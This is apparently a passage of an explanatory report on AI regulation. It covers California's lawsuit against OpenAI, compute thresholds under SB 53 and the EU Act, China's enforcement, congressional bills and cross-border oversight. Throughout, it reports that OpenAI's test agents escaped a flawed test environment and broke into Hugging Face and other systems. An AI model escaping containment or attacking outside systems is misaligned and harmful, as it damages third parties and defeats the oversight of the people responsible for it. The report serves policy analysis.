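California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The state was not satisfied with OpenAI's reply to the subpoena, which its complaint describes as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

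The complaint's caption cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. The first is the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but knowingly used a flawed test environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The second law, which dates from 1872, allows officials to stop a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or obstructs a whole community.

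SB 53 could still be relevant to the case. Prosecutors can use the unfair competition law against a business practice that breaks another law, and Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies are part of the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53, the alleged conduct would violate both laws.

The older laws may also carry heavier penalties. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California $302 million for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. Public nuisance law has no fixed limit, because a court can make the defendant pay to remove the danger. Several California cities and counties used it against lead paint manufacturers and won a $305 million settlement.

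The paint case took nineteen years and the mesh case almost seven, and both concerned products that had reached large numbers of people. OpenAI may well argue that a test that has ended endangers nobody. Bonta argues in the complaint that OpenAI's testing is a continuing threat to any computer connected to the internet, and he lists similar attacks that have come to light since the one on Hugging Face, including one on a foreign government's health database. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

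A nuisance law from 1872 has no computing threshold, no exemption for research and no minimum number of injured people, so new technology has not made it outdated. But because the law is so general, it gives developers very little guidance. An engineer cannot learn from it how to build a secure test environment, and a judge with no technical training may have to decide the matter years later. SB 53 was supposed to supply the detail, but its definitions seem to exclude the first serious case.

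### How a computing threshold ages

Lawmakers measure models by training computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because a high threshold spares small firms. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU's 10^25 threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, but about a third of California's threshold.

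Computation is a poor measure of what a model can do, which is what lawmakers care about. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 10^26 in 2026 and about 3 × 10^25 in 2027. It would be just as dangerous but would have dropped below the legal threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were among the most capable anywhere. Those models already fall below the computing threshold used in both SB 1047 and SB 53. Newsom warned of a similar problem when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the largest, but he signed SB 53 a year later.

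SB 53 counts the computation used in the first training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes to an earlier model. If a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. But the definition does not mention the computation that a large model uses to write training data for a smaller one. The explanatory text of the EU's Act does, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the European threshold by training a small model on a large one's output.

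Which companies SB 53 still covers depends on the duty. A company that has ever trained a model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, and remains one even if its next model is smaller. The table assumes annual revenue above $500 million.

| Developer's history | Framework required? | Report on its newest model required? |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model is above the threshold | Yes | Yes |
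| An earlier model was above it, the newest is below | Yes | No |
| Has never trained or begun a model above it | No | No |

Anthropic has published a framework under SB 53 and would remain covered even if it never trained another model above the threshold. But if Kaplan's figures count later training as the statute does, the law required no report for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and an escape by one of them would not count as a critical safety incident, however much harm it did. To its credit, Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports anyway, but the public is again relying on a voluntary practice.

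A new developer could fall outside California's law entirely. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that startled American developers at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train by the same rule of thumb, one thirtieth of California's threshold. The law would have imposed no duties on its developer for that model, whatever the developer's revenue.

A threshold can also become too low. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations, and the EU may end up requiring risk assessments for models that are no longer remarkable. The Commission can deal with both problems without a new law, because the Act lets it change the threshold and single out a model below it that has comparable abilities. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

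*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes that laws regulate companies based on features such as their spending on AI research, instead of judging each model separately. This would suit a company whose most dangerous work happens before it has a product. It would not catch a small laboratory that makes a dangerous discovery on a small budget, and probably no simple threshold would.

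### China enforces sooner, against different dangers

Chinese regulators have acted against far more AI products than European or American regulators have. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register if their service could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it reported acting against more than 3,500 products, such as apps and agents, and removing some 960,000 pieces of content.

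The rules are also unusually easy to check. A national technical standard has companies test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Companies must register a service before releasing it, so they have to do the testing first, and the regulator can keep an unregistered service off the market without winning a lawsuit.

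Most of this effort goes into controlling models' output. The assessments cover discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets, but banned political content comes first. The campaign's figures measure the regulator's activity, not whether Chinese developers keep experimental agents contained, which was the problem at OpenAI. China has shown that a government can enforce AI rules quickly when it controls entry to the market and faces little resistance from courts. But the power to approve every service also lets the government silence critics, as press licensing did in seventeenth-century England.

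### What Congress might add

The United States has no comparable federal law. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for one, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, though their other provisions differ.

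| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies; developers are liable when models harm outsiders in unintended ways; the regulator can limit how fast abilities grow |

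Requiring approval before release would work much like certifying aircraft. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a rule about release would not by itself have stopped them. The SAFE AI Act addresses the problem more directly. Under it, evaluators inside the company might have noticed the escape before Hugging Face did, and Hugging Face could have claimed for its losses without having to rely on nuisance law.

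Unlike California's regulator, the FRONTIER Act's could block a dangerous model but would have no binding standards. It would therefore have to defend its view of what counts as dangerous each time, probably against a company that knew the model better. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin until 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in the middle of 2028.

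A separate bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At that rate, a developer that saved $200 million by skipping a test would have to pay for 800 days before the penalty cancelled the gain. A daily fine works better against a company that refuses to fix a continuing problem, because the total fine grows until the company fixes it.

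The AI Safety Board would also be part of the Commerce Department, where some export investigators have accused their superiors of obstructing smuggling cases. A president who wanted American companies to win the AI race could restrain a new AI regulator in the same way. Leaving state laws in place provides some protection, since California's attorney general does not answer to the Commerce Secretary.

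### Oversight across borders

Even a well-run national regulator has limited reach beyond its borders. A model that escapes in California can attack a server in Graz, and the Austrian authorities have no inspectors at OpenAI. Virkkunen similarly warns that incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. It hopes Washington will be more interested after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has said that the effort will take time.

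Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, and the open letter to EU leaders calls for the EU to support it. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, reviews their progress and recommends standards, but it cannot force them to act. If Canada's board followed the same model, it could collect incident reports from many countries and warn the others, which would have helped in the months between the attack on RubyGems and its discovery. Governments could probably agree on this fairly soon, because sharing a warning requires little of them.

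A government gives up much more when it holds back a national champion, and a board that can only make recommendations would struggle to persuade it to do so. The Financial Action Task Force gets around this problem because banks avoid the countries on its grey list. An AI board would need similar leverage, such as an agreement among its members to deny advanced chips or market access to developers that refuse inspections. The United States would have to take part, since American companies design most of those chips and train many of the models that inspectors would most want to see.
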